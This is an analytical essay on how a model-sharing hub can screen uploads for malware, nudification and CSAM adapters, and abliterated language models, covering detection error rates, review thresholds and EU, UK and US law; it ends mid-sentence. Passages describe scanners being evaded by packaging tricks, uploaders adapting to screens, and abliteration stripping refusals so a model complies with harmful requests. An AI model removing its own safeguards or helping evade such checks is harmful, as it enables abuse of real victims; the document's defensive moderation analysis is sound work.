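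Hugging Face uses PickleScan, one of the four. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, and it flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it could read. The study also found that all 21 model files Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 were harmless. These were real warnings on models that many people downloaded, although popular files are an unusual sample because a malicious file may well disappear before it becomes popular.

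PickleScan's false positive rate was only 6.3% on the 252 harmless files that Ali and Case used. Different versions of the scanner may explain part of the gap between this result and that of Qin and colleagues, but the mix of files also matters, because Qin and colleagues deliberately included the 21 files that Hugging Face called unsafe. A false positive rate depends on the files tested, so a hub should not expect a published figure to hold for its own uploads.

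Recall also changed between the laboratory and the hub:

| Scanner | Share flagged of 84 malicious benchmark files | Share flagged of 41 malicious uploads |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 94% | 56% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 93% |
| Fickling | 2% | 80% |

Fickling did badly on the benchmark because it could not read a common type of file. The right-hand column leaves out any malicious upload that ModelShield missed, so it doesn't estimate recall across the whole hub. Even so, PickleScan did worse on the hub uploads in that column than its 94% suggested.

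Malware is also easier to detect than concealed purpose, because an expert can usually establish what a suspicious file's code does by taking it apart. Taking apart an adapter may not reveal why somebody made it.

### What small tests allow

Most tests for harmful specialisation have been evaluated on far fewer examples than the malware scanners. Gaussian probing caught every CSAM adapter for its three base models (18, 34 and 74 adapters), but the lower 95% bounds on its recall are about 85%, 92% and 96%. At those bounds, it would miss up to 15, 8 or 4 of the 100 harmful uploads in the invented month. The example uses 96% because it is the best of the three bounds.

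If a test raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at one-sided 95% confidence. The age detector that Africa and colleagues built made no confident errors on 627 unrelated adapters, so its rate could be as high as 0.48%. At that rate, it would falsely flag about 480 of 99,900 harmless uploads, and with 96% recall its precision would be 17%. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, so its rate could be as high as 1.2%.

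A hub would have to test about 28,000 harmless uploads without a false alarm to show that nine in ten flags would be correct at a base rate of 0.1%. It has plenty of uploads to choose from, but confirming that they are harmless would take a lot of work.

These bounds also assume that the examples are independent and resemble what the hub will receive. Thirty-four adapters made by five people are much weaker evidence than 34 made by 34 people.

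### Choosing a threshold

A hub can't tell from a high AUROC where to set the threshold, or even whether a good threshold exists. For example, two very different tests can both have an AUROC of 0.95. Test A scores 90 of the 100 harmful uploads above every harmless one and scatters the other ten at random among the harmless ones, so the hub can catch 90 harmful uploads with no false flags. Test B scores every harmful upload above 95% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 5%, so the hub catches nothing until it has flagged the 4,995 harmless uploads in that 5%.

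AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half the hub, so it can be misleading. For example, giving Egler and colleagues' auditing agent every tool lowered its AUROC but raised its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

Plain accuracy is even less informative, since a program that flagged nothing would be correct on about 99.9% of the uploads in the invented month. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of their automated moderation's "accuracy" but doesn't define the word. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that it should mean precision and recall. Their simple keyword filter for news comments was right nearly 95% of the time but removed only 33% of the toxic ones.

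A hub can derive the threshold from what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that an upload is harmful given its score, M the cost of leaving a harmful upload alone, and W the cost of acting against a harmless one. Acting makes sense when qM is greater than (1 − q)W, which means

q > W / (W + M)

The probability of harm that justifies acting on a flag depends on the action. If missing a harmful upload is 500 times as bad as wasting a reviewer's time on a harmless one, the hub should review any upload with more than a 0.2% probability of being harmful. If removing a harmless model is as bad as leaving a harmful one up, the hub should not automatically remove any model whose probability is below 50%. The average flagged upload in the example has a probability of about 9%, which is high enough for a review but far too low for automatic removal.

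Setting M and W requires a value judgement. Wei and colleagues connect false positives with freedom of expression and misses with the right to be free from discrimination, and point out that a platform balances the two whenever it picks a threshold. A hub could reasonably set M much higher for a model that generates CSAM than for one that swears.

The formula also needs an accurate value of q, and a classifier's raw score may be far from it. Researchers often train classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A score of 90% from such a classifier means odds of 9 to 1 that an upload is harmful, in a collection where half the uploads are. On a hub where one upload in a thousand is harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

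In practice, staff time may determine the threshold before any of these considerations do. At 15 minutes a flag, reviewing 1,095 flags takes about 274 hours a month, or two to three people who each spend 120 hours reviewing. At a false positive rate of 4.21%, a hub would need nine people, at least as many as Civitai reportedly employed in 2023. A hub with fewer reviewers can rank the flags by score and review as many as time allows, starting with the highest, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

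Reviewers also make mistakes. If they uphold 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, the hub removes about 91 harmful models and 20 harmless ones, so nearly one removal in five is wrong.

### Adding a second check

A second automatic check could shrink the pile before anyone looks at it. Suppose the second check also has 96% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the hub keeps only the uploads that both checks flag. The result depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes:

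| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 96 | 999 | 9% |
| Both checks, independent errors | 92 | 10 | 90% |
| Both checks, second repeats half the false flags | 92 | 500 | 16% |

The table assumes that the second check misses 4% of the harmful uploads that reach it. Even 50% precision requires the second check to repeat no more than about 9% of the first check's false flags.

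Existing malware scanners fall well short of that. On Ali and Case's 252 harmless files, ModelScan and PickleScan each raised 16 false alarms, on the same 16 files, because both flag the same ordinary programming function. If their errors had been independent, both would have flagged only about one file in common. Requiring both scanners to agree would therefore have removed no false alarms.

Qin and colleagues got much better results by adding a different kind of evidence. Their scanner, DITTO, traces how a file would use each suspicious function, without running the file, and a language model assesses whether that use looks like normal loading. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. With a different language model, it wrongly flagged only three but missed 24 malicious files. With a third, it made no mistakes. Changing the language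 model shifted the balance between the two kinds of error, as changing a threshold would.

DITTO's precision was 93% on a benchmark in which about 9% of the files were malicious. If only 8 in 10,000 were malicious, as in Ali and Case's sample, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10%. Malicious files would be more common among files in the risky format than among all models, so precision on a working hub might be somewhat higher.

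For adapters, the obvious pair is a test of the weights and a test of the activations. Africa and colleagues got encouraging gains from averaging the two, but they were sorting harmless adapters by subject, so their result doesn't show how often both tests would wrongly flag the same adapter. Both respond to what the adapter draws, so both could well wrongly flag one trained on family portraits. Evidence from outside the file, such as the account's other uploads, seems more likely to be wrong about different adapters.

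A hub can instead flag every model that at least one check flags. With two independent checks, this raises recall to 99.8% but nearly doubles the false flags, to 1,988. Hugging Face's malware labels work roughly like this. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), the site displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, and as a result it marked some harmless models "Unsafe". It also marked files "Safe" when none of the scanners supported their format.

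Adding scanners doesn't always increase detections, either. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on synthetic files, grouped so that copies of a file counted once. ModelAudit alone flagged all 70 malicious groups and 60 of the 65 harmless ones, and adding the other two scanners changed neither number. ModelScan made no mistakes in the cases it could judge, but it could judge only half of them. Requiring ModelAudit and ModelScan to agree would have produced no false flags but caught only 22 of the 70 malicious groups. A hub also has to decide in advance how to handle checks that don't finish, because treating them as passes lets harmful files through.

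### When the labels come from tags

Calculating these error rates requires knowing which test examples are harmful. Researchers who collect uploads from a hub often rely on tags, descriptions and user reports, which are unreliable. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that uploaders often label adapters specialised in sexual content as safe for work.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 adapters tagged as harmless, and 20 of them are in fact harmful. A test with 96% recall and a true false positive rate of 1% will flag about 19 of those 20 and 10 of the other 980. The researcher counts 29 false positives and reports a rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the real one. In general, if a share m of the "harmless" set is really harmful, the measured rate is

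(1 − m)F + mR

Wrong labels can also make a test look more accurate than it is. If the labels come from a program that checks preview images, and the test relies on those images too, both will make the same mistakes, and the researcher will count them as successes. A researcher who takes harmful examples from honestly tagged uploads measures recall only on adapters whose uploaders aren't hiding anything. An uploader who writes a false description may also train the adapter differently, and the test set will contain few such adapters or none.

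Even carefully built benchmarks contain errors. Ali and Case, and separately Qin and colleagues, found the same harmless file among the malicious examples of a published malware benchmark. More often, the dispute is over what "malicious" means. ModelShield missed 37 files in that benchmark, but 23 of them ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. The 23 are misses if the goal is to find files that demonstrate an attack, but not if the goal is to find files that do damage. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) used an even broader category, files saved in unsafe formats. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged 38% of the 13,466 files, but this isn't its recall for malware, because a file in an unsafe format may be harmless.

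### Estimating what the screen missed

The hub can estimate precision fairly simply by reviewing a random sample of flagged uploads and counting how many are harmful. To estimate recall, it has to look for harmful uploads among the 98,905 that the screen did not flag.

Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 of the unflagged uploads at random, which takes 750 hours at 15 minutes each, and find none that are harmful. As many as 0.1% of all the unflagged uploads, or about 99, could still be harmful. Since the screen caught 96 harmful uploads, its recall could be anywhere from 49% to 100%.

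Hubs can make better use of reviewers' time by examining suspicious uploads more often. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe how Pinterest does this every day. Its system is more likely to select posts with many views or high risk scores, but every post has some chance of selection. Each result is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a harmful post with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten posts. This keeps the extra sampling of risky posts from biasing the prevalence estimate. A hub could use downloads in place of views to estimate what share of downloads go to harmful models.

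Wei and colleagues tested a related method, which groups unflagged items by score and samples each group separately. It needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. But 4.1% of the unflagged comments in their data were toxic, about a thousand times the share in the invented month if recall really is 96%. When harmful cases are rare, even a targeted search can find too few. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sampled both flagged and unflagged cases in another field, had difficulty reaching its target of 100 confirmed positives, and had wide confidence intervals for recall.

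Targeted sampling is also weakest against successful concealment. Suppose reviewers use 1,000 of their 3,000 checks on the 5,000 unflagged uploads with the highest scores and the other 2,000 on the remaining 93,905. They are more likely to find near misses, but if they find nothing in the larger group, it could still contain about 140 harmful uploads. A well-disguised adapter would be in that group because its score is low.

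The reviewers' own errors matter here as well. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller with a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. If f is the labeller's false positive rate and r its recall, a measured share s can be corrected to

(s − f) / (r − f)

For example, if a screen flags 0.2% of models (s), has a false positive rate of 0.1% (f) and detects 90% of the models that have a concealed purpose (r), the corrected share is 0.11%. Pinterest uses language models to label its samples and regularly checks them against human experts.

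Records that a hub already keeps can help check the error rates it claims. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, and that confirmed user reports set a minimum for the number of misses. Suppose a hub removes 100 models, promises that no more than 5% of removals will be wrong, and reverses eight on appeal. At least 8% of its removals were wrong, so it has broken its promise, however few of the other uploaders appealed. If the screen catches 96 harmful uploads and users report ten more that the hub confirms, its recall is at most 96/106, or about 91%.

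Both arguments require the second decision to use the same rules and evidence as the first. They also work in only one direction, because an absence of successful appeals may just mean that nobody appealed. These records therefore cannot replace a sample.

### When uploaders adapt

A measured error rate may not last, because uploaders can adapt once they know about a screen. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' rescaling experiment, the false positive rate of the raw-weight classifier rose by 20% when it could no longer use the size of the updates. They warn that tests relying on such by-products of training will degrade quickly once people start imitating ordinary uploads.

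Malware authors have already adapted to scanners. Ali and Case found a malicious model whose files were packaged in a way that other researchers had described as able to get past hub scanners. The model gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it, and people downloaded it 108 times over three days before ModelShield flagged it.

A hub's operators may not notice a fall in recall. If recall in the invented month dropped from 96% to 56%, 44 harmful uploads would get through instead of 4, but total flags would fall only from 1,095 to 1,055. Reviewers would confirm fewer flags as harmful, but the same would happen if people were uploading fewer harmful models. To tell which had happened, the operators would have to check a fresh sample of unflagged uploads or test the screen on a new set of known harmful examples.

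Harmless uploads also change, for instance when a new base model or training program becomes popular, and this can raise the false positive rate. The hub would notice such a rise much sooner, because an increase from 1% to 2% would add 999 flags a month to the reviewers' queue.

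## Deciding what a model is for

After a reviewer confirms what a flagged upload does, the hub still has to decide whether somebody made or offered it for that use, which can be a very different question.

An adapter called "Style test 4" has an empty model card. A regional television presenter, who has not consented to its creation or use, complains to the hub that it depicts her. She sends ten photographs, and a likeness check confirms that she is the person depicted. The file's header describes 40 training pictures, all of a clothed woman in a studio. The same account offers six adapters for making pornography, and the card for one of them recommends loading it with "Style test 4".

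### Five kinds of evidence

A model's ability to produce prohibited material is the weakest evidence of its purpose, since most of the popular image-editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tried could do so. A missing capability can be more informative. A supposed malware generator that can't write a working program poses little danger, although its uploader may still have intended it to produce malware.

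A model that produces the material more readily than its base model provides stronger evidence, because somebody's training or editing caused the difference. That person may not have intended it, though. Even training on recipes can weaken refusals, and comparing an upload with the wrong parent can blame one uploader for another's work. In the example, the adapter is better than its base model at drawing the presenter's face, but that alone does not show why anyone wants the face.

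Training data are better evidence of purpose because somebody usually chose them. Someone who collects 40 photographs of one presenter, for example, does so deliberately. But the data can make a model look more or less suspicious than it is. A developer building a detector for fraudulent emails has to train it on fraudulent emails, while the maker of "Style test 4" needed only ordinary studio pictures.

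An uploader who offers a model for a harmful use has nearly admitted its purpose, even if the model works badly. Besides the model card, a reviewer can look at the preview pictures, the links, the neighbouring files and the uploader's answers to questions. Statements that count against the uploader deserve more weight than reassuring ones, because few people would falsely advertise a model for abuse, except as a joke or a boast, while anyone with something to hide might write "for research only".

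How people use a model shows what harm it does, but it is poor evidence of what the uploader originally wanted. Visitors to AI Forensics' own demos, for instance, sent mostly sexual requests. Use becomes better evidence once the uploader knows about it. Someone who reads fifty comments about making pornography with an adapter, answers them helpfully and leaves the adapter up has accepted that use.

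A reviewer can combine evidence by multiplying odds. In the invented month of 100,000 uploads, the odds that a flagged upload was harmful were 96 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. Suppose that 60% of the correctly flagged uploads come from accounts that advertise pornography of real people, compared with 2% of the wrongly flagged ones. Finding such an account multiplies the odds by 60/2, or 30:

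96/999 × 30 ≈ 2.9

The probability is now about 74%. This calculation is valid only if, given whether the upload is harmful, the account's other uploads are independent of whatever caused the flag. Capability, specialisation and training data are not independent of each other in this way. An adapter trained on a face can draw that face, and draws it more readily than its base model, so all three reflect one fact. A reviewer who treated them as three separate pieces of evidence, each multiplying the odds by ten, would get odds a hundred times too high.

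### What the hubs' rules depend on

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record of Hugging Face's content policy in May 2026, includes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". To apply the word "designed", a reviewer has to consider the choices somebody made when building the model. The policy also covers content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". That phrase suits a virus better than a model, which does nothing until a user types a request. Read broadly, it could cover any model that will write malware when asked, including many that nobody built for that purpose.

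Hugging Face has a separate rule for sexual content, which Bouchaud and Semenzin describe as a ban on generating it without explicit consent. "Style test 4" draws a clothed presenter, so a reviewer who looked only at that file would probably find no violation in its design. A reviewer who treated it and the pornographic adapter as one product would remove both.

GitHub, which hosts software code, has a broader rule for synthetic media. It prohibits projects that are designed for making NCII, CSAM or violent extremist propaganda, or that encourage or suggest such use. Staff evaluate each project in context and may consider its configuration, marketing, documentation, linked sites and maintainer support, along with anything else that indicates "a likelihood of furthering" a prohibited use. The recommendation to combine the two adapters would almost certainly be enough to break this rule.

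GitHub is much more lenient with security research. *Active Malware or Exploits* allows people to publish working attack code because defenders learn from it, and GitHub assumes that those who publish it mean well. The policy prohibits using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, such as by delivering malware to victims. If attackers abuse a research project very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually temporarily and by requiring a login. It also recommends that researchers openly describe any dangerous content and provide a contact for complaints. It makes sense for this policy to be more lenient than the deepfake rule because defenders need to study real exploits, while nobody needs to make intimate pictures of someone without their consent.

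### The European ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate NCII or CSAM. The EU adopted the ban in July 2026, and it began to apply on 2 December. A provider may not put a system on the market if making such material is its "intended purpose". A provider also may not release a system whose design, training or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless the system has adequate safeguards.

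The rule on foreseeable outcomes matters most for models whose purpose is concealed. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what providers write in their instructions, advertising and technical documents, and an uploader who leaves the model card blank provides almost none of this. But a regulator can still examine and run the system to judge whether an outcome is foreseeable and reproducible.

This rule still lets developers build systems that are technically able to make such images, according to the recitals (the explanatory notes) in the official text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). But developers need reasonable safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently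 unlikely. When people get round them, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, and regulators should take into account how the developer released it, including as open source.

It is unclear how the ban applies to "Style test 4". The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when something is added, such as a user interface. An adapter is even less complete than a model. A regulator could argue that the two adapters and their base model form one system, with its intended purpose stated on the pornographic adapter's card. Without that card, the regulator would have to rely on the rule about foreseeable outcomes and show that loading a second adapter is not a "significant technical modification". That argument seems reasonable because loading an adapter takes only a few clicks, but nobody has tested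 it in court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

Different rules apply to users, who break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited material, so an accidental nude image does not count. For NCII, the person depicted must have explicitly consented to that particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to pose for a nude photograph is not consent to have a model generate others.

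Before the ban took effect, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against holding developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others, which it feared would paralyse independent research and favour the largest companies. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that the new rules take account of this concern by making anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, responsible for the modified system. The original developer of an image model therefore shouldn't have to answer for every copy whose safeguards others have removed, though a person who uploads such a copy may have to.

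### Two offences in England and Wales

Making or supplying a nudification tool has been a crime in England and Wales since 29 June 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a thing for use in generating purported intimate images, meaning realistic fake intimate pictures of an adult. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would think the thing was for that use, rather than what the uploader privately thought.

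The offence fits adapters better than the European ban does. A "thing" includes information in electronic form, and it only has to facilitate making the images. "Style test 4" would very probably qualify, because a reasonable person would notice the recommendation on the other card. Without the recommendation, the account's six pornographic adapters would still be part of the circumstances, but a jury might well hesitate.

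The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, is guidance for police on the offences named in its title, which carry a maximum sentence of three years. A person has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the generator to make such images without consent, so someone who builds a tool for consenting adults has to think about misuse from the start.

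The section *Child sexual abuse image-generators* of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence for CSAM tools, but its official text shows that it was still not in force in August 2026. The offence depends on whether somebody made or adapted a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" CSAM, and the maximum sentence is five years. The section has no reasonable-person clause, so courts may have to decide whether "for use" refers to what the maker wanted or to what the thing is evidently suited to. The offence would not apply to "Style test 4", which depicts an adult. If the subject were under 18, the recommendation to combine the adapter with a pornographic one would again be the strongest evidence.

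Neither offence applies to a host that didn't know what a file was when someone uploaded it and promptly removes it after finding out. A flag that is right 9% of the time is unlikely to count as knowledge, but a reviewer's confirmation could. A hub that screens its uploads therefore has to be ready to act on what it finds. If it confirms that a file is a nudification tool and leaves it up, it may be in a worse legal position than a hub that never looked.

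### Drug paraphernalia

American courts dealt with a similar problem decades earlier. A pipe looks much the same whether the buyer wants it for tobacco or cannabis. The village of Hoffman Estates, in Illinois, required a licence from any business selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside sued, arguing that the wording was too vague to follow.

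The Supreme Court upheld the rule in Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982). The justices read "designed for use" as referring to the features a manufacturer gives an object. The phrase covers at least items that people use mainly with drugs because of those features, but not an ordinary pipe. "Marketed for use" refers to how a retailer deliberately displays and sells things. Flipside had displayed pipes and coloured rolling papers close to the drug magazine High Times and a guide to growing marijuana, so it had ample warning that it needed a licence.

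By this reasoning, "Style test 4" is marketed for making NCII, though not designed for it. A likeness adapter has many ordinary uses, but the uploader recommends this one alongside a pornographic adapter, as the shop put pipes beside drug magazines. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found similar arrangements on websites. They searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and identified 22 members on "gateway" pages that put links to AI generation tools next to a politician's biography or portrait. The tool is the same wherever it is linked, but the surrounding page makes the intended use plain. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to also cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

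In Posters 'N' Things v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal law on equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with drugs. It held that "primarily intended" refers to how customers in general are likely to use an item, regardless of what the seller intends. To convict a seller, prosecutors also had to prove that the seller knew about that likely use. Under the law, courts were to consider instructions, advertising, how the item was displayed, whether the seller was a legitimate supplier of such goods, and whether the item had lawful uses in the community.

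To apply this test, a hub would have to estimate what most people who download "Style test 4" do with it. It can't see their computers, but it could check what else they download. The likely use would be fairly clear if 85 of the adapter's 100 downloaders also took the pornographic adapter that recommends it, and much less clear if only five did. The knowledge requirement also protects the uploader of an innocent adapter that other people later use for abuse, at least until somebody tells the uploader what is happening.

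### Copyright and dual-use technology

Copyright law is more lenient towards the makers of dual-use technology. In Sony v. Universal City Studios (1984), film studios wanted to hold Sony responsible for customers who copied television programmes with its video recorders. The Supreme Court refused because the recorders were "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. An equivalent rule for models would protect the maker of a general image editor. An adapter trained to generate images of one presenter has fewer lawful uses, but its uploader could point to satire or ordinary fan pictures.

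In MGM v. Grokster (2005), the Supreme Court limited that protection, holding that a company can be liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, even if the product has lawful uses. The case concerned companies that distributed file-sharing software. An expert hired by the copyright owners estimated that nearly 90% of the files available through one network were copyrighted works. The Court found evidence of unlawful intent in the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service known for piracy. They also hadn't tried to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising income grew with use of the software. The Court added that failing to filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

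The card recommending "Style test 4" resembles the promotion in Grokster, so the uploader could not rely on satire as a possible use. The missing filter would be weak evidence of purpose, as it was in Grokster, especially because most adapters have no filter.

The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability in March 2026. In Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment, a jury had awarded record companies a billion dollars because an internet provider kept serving customers it knew were accused of piracy. The Court held that a provider is liable in this way only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. The copyright owner can show intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

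By analogy, a hub would not be responsible for an adapter merely because it knew that some downloaders would misuse it, whereas the uploader's recommendation could count as inducement. In England and Wales, by contrast, a host keeps its exemption only if it promptly removes a generator once it knows about it. The copyright cases determine when a court can make one party pay for another's infringement, so they don't stop a hub from adopting stricter rules. A hub has good reason to do so for NCII, since money can make up for lost music sales much more easily than for an intimate picture that has spread online.

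### Abliterated models

An abliterated language model's purpose is harder to infer, because removing refusals doesn't point to any particular victim or use. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an abliterated version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber use. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models labelled "unrestricted" or "abliterated", including another version of GLM-5.3. The uploader said this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it.

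Hugging Face removed one of these models and left the others. Marketing could explain the difference, but Stokel-Walker also found models from other accounts that were openly marketed for offensive cybersecurity. The makers of one claimed it had generated working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and not others, so outsiders can't tell whether it was applying a rule or responding to a single complaint.

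Critics worry about models that are both highly capable and willing to comply with harmful requests. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, argues that anyone can now get nearly the best available capabilities without safeguards, whatever they intend. His company sells protection against such attacks, but his concern has independent support. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions had been removed. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he thinks distributing such models to everyone without restriction is a different matter.

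The tool developer who called an abliterated model "an answering machine" replies that the edit alone does not make a model's use malicious. The evidence on specialisation supports this, since the edit changes which requests a model refuses without targeting cyberattacks any more than medical questions or violent fiction. The 12% success rate also reflects skill that GLM-5.3 already had. Removing refusals makes that skill easier to use but doesn't teach the model to write exploits.

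Andrew Arditi, who helped establish the science behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". In 2024, he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. That finding can be used to argue for or against banning edited copies. If safeguards are so easy to remove, a ban won't stop capable attackers from making their own copies, but leaving the copies up lets everyone else use them without doing that work.

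The tests give different answers depending on how the uploader presents the model. The European ban and the two offences in England and Wales concern images and similar material, so they would not normally apply to a model that writes only text. The other tests would probably work out as follows:

| Test | Marketed for offensive cyber use | Tagged only "abliterated" |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's "designed to" | Prohibited if the uploader means unlawful attacks | Allowed |
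| GitHub's rule on exploits | Allowed unless it directly supports unlawful attacks | Allowed |
| Flipside's "marketed for use" | Covered if the uploader means unlawful attacks | Not covered |
| Likely use, from Posters 'N' Things | Depends on what most downloaders do | Depends on what most downloaders do |
| Sony and Grokster | Inducement, if the uploader promotes crime | Protected by its lawful uses |

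Even the word "offensive" is ambiguous. Companies hire offensive security specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and they might reasonably want a model that doesn't refuse. These specialists may also write imitation ransomware to test a client's defences. A reviewer would need to look for more specific evidence, such as advice on choosing victims or avoiding the police.

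A hub could avoid much of this uncertainty by judging a model's purpose separately from its risk. It would remove a model, or penalise its uploader, only if it had evidence that the uploader offered the model for unlawful attacks. It could restrict access to any model that both performs well on an exploit-writing test and rarely refuses harmful requests, without accusing the uploader of wrongdoing. Reviewers can measure both properties by running the model, and the same rule would apply to every upload, however its uploader describes it.

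Such a rule would also restrict models that people want for fiction or medical questions if those models were good at writing exploits. Logging in and accepting conditions would be a modest burden for these users, but it would not hinder attackers much unless the hub checked their identities.

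## Notice, reasons and appeal for uploaders and victims

While a reviewer works out what "Style test 4" is for, the hub has to decide whether to keep it available for download. Leaving it up could harm the presenter, but blocking downloads immediately could be unfair to an uploader who has an innocent explanation.

### Hold, restrict or remove

A hub that screens uploads on arrival can hold the flagged ones until someone reviews them, or publish them and review them later. In the invented month, the first check flagged 96 harmful uploads and 999 harmless ones. If reviewers take two days to reach each flag, holding all the flagged uploads delays 999 harmless ones by two days. Publishing them all leaves 96 harmful models up for two days, and the hub can't recall the copies people download. The malicious model that Ali and Case found had 108 downloads in three days. At that rate, 96 such models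 would be downloaded about 6,900 times in two days, though most new uploads probably get far fewer downloads.

A short delay does much less damage than a wrongful removal, so weaker evidence can justify it. But the same uploaders would face most of the delays. A company that makes adapters for children's clothing catalogues might wait two days for every upload. A hub could limit the delays by publishing anything its reviewers haven't reached within, say, three days, except where it suspects CSAM.

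After a review, a hub has several options short of removal. The Hugging Face policy that ConductAtlas recorded includes asking the uploader for changes, "unranking" the model and adding a "Not For All Audiences" tag. GitHub may lower a project's visibility, disable it, or hide or suspend the account. A reasonable scale, matching the evidence to the cost of a mistake, might look like this:

| Response | Cost of a mistake | Evidence that would justify it |
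|---|---|---|
| Hold for a few days | Delay | A high score on a screening test |
| Warning label | Fewer casual visitors | A reviewer's test of what the model produces |
| Lower ranking, or no browser demo | Fewer users, perhaps without the uploader noticing | The same test, plus some sign of misuse |
| Login or approval before download | Less privacy for downloaders | Measured capability for serious harm |
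| Removal | Loss of the model to everyone who relies on it | A reviewer's finding that it breaks a rule, with evidence beyond the score |
| Suspension of the account | Loss of all the uploader's work | Repeated or plainly deliberate violations |

Reporting an uploader to the police is hard to place on this scale. It is a serious step, but a hub that suspects a CSAM adapter can't lawfully run it to check, so an outside authority may be the only one able to. A screening score alone still wouldn't justify a report, because most of the people reported on that basis could be innocent. A reviewer should first look at the file's header, its hash and the rest of the uploader's account.

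For "Style test 4", the recommendation on the other adapter's card is enough to justify removing both files. Suspending the account is a separate question. GitHub (2021) says it takes "the least restrictive approach", which normally means acting against one project and leaving the account alone. That spares an uploader's unrelated work but does little to stop repeat violations. When Hugging Face removed some of the models that Transformer reported in 2025, it didn't ban the uploaders, and a brief further search of their accounts found many more deepfake models. After a warning, each new violation is stronger evidence that the uploader means to break the rules, which makes suspension easier to justify.

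### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out a procedure for most of these decisions. It does not require hosts to monitor everything users upload, and a hub that screens voluntarily and in good faith doesn't lose its protection from liability just for doing so. As Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains, the duties grow with the type and size of the service. For a public model hub, they work out roughly as follows:

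| Duty | Small hub | Medium or large hub | Over 45 million monthly EU users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A way to report illegal content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal complaints and outside settlement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessments and independent audits | No | No | Yes |

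A small company has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. Civitai may well have qualified in 2023. Hugging Face is too big to qualify, since its annualized revenue was $100 million by June 2026, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was below the 45 million threshold in 2023, when GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million EU users. Hugging Face now has 18 million users worldwide, which suggests it is still below the threshold, but the threshold also counts people who visit without an account. Nvidia's purchase would not change the result, because the threshold depends on the number of users, not on who owns the service.

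For a hub of Hugging Face's size, the procedure has five steps:

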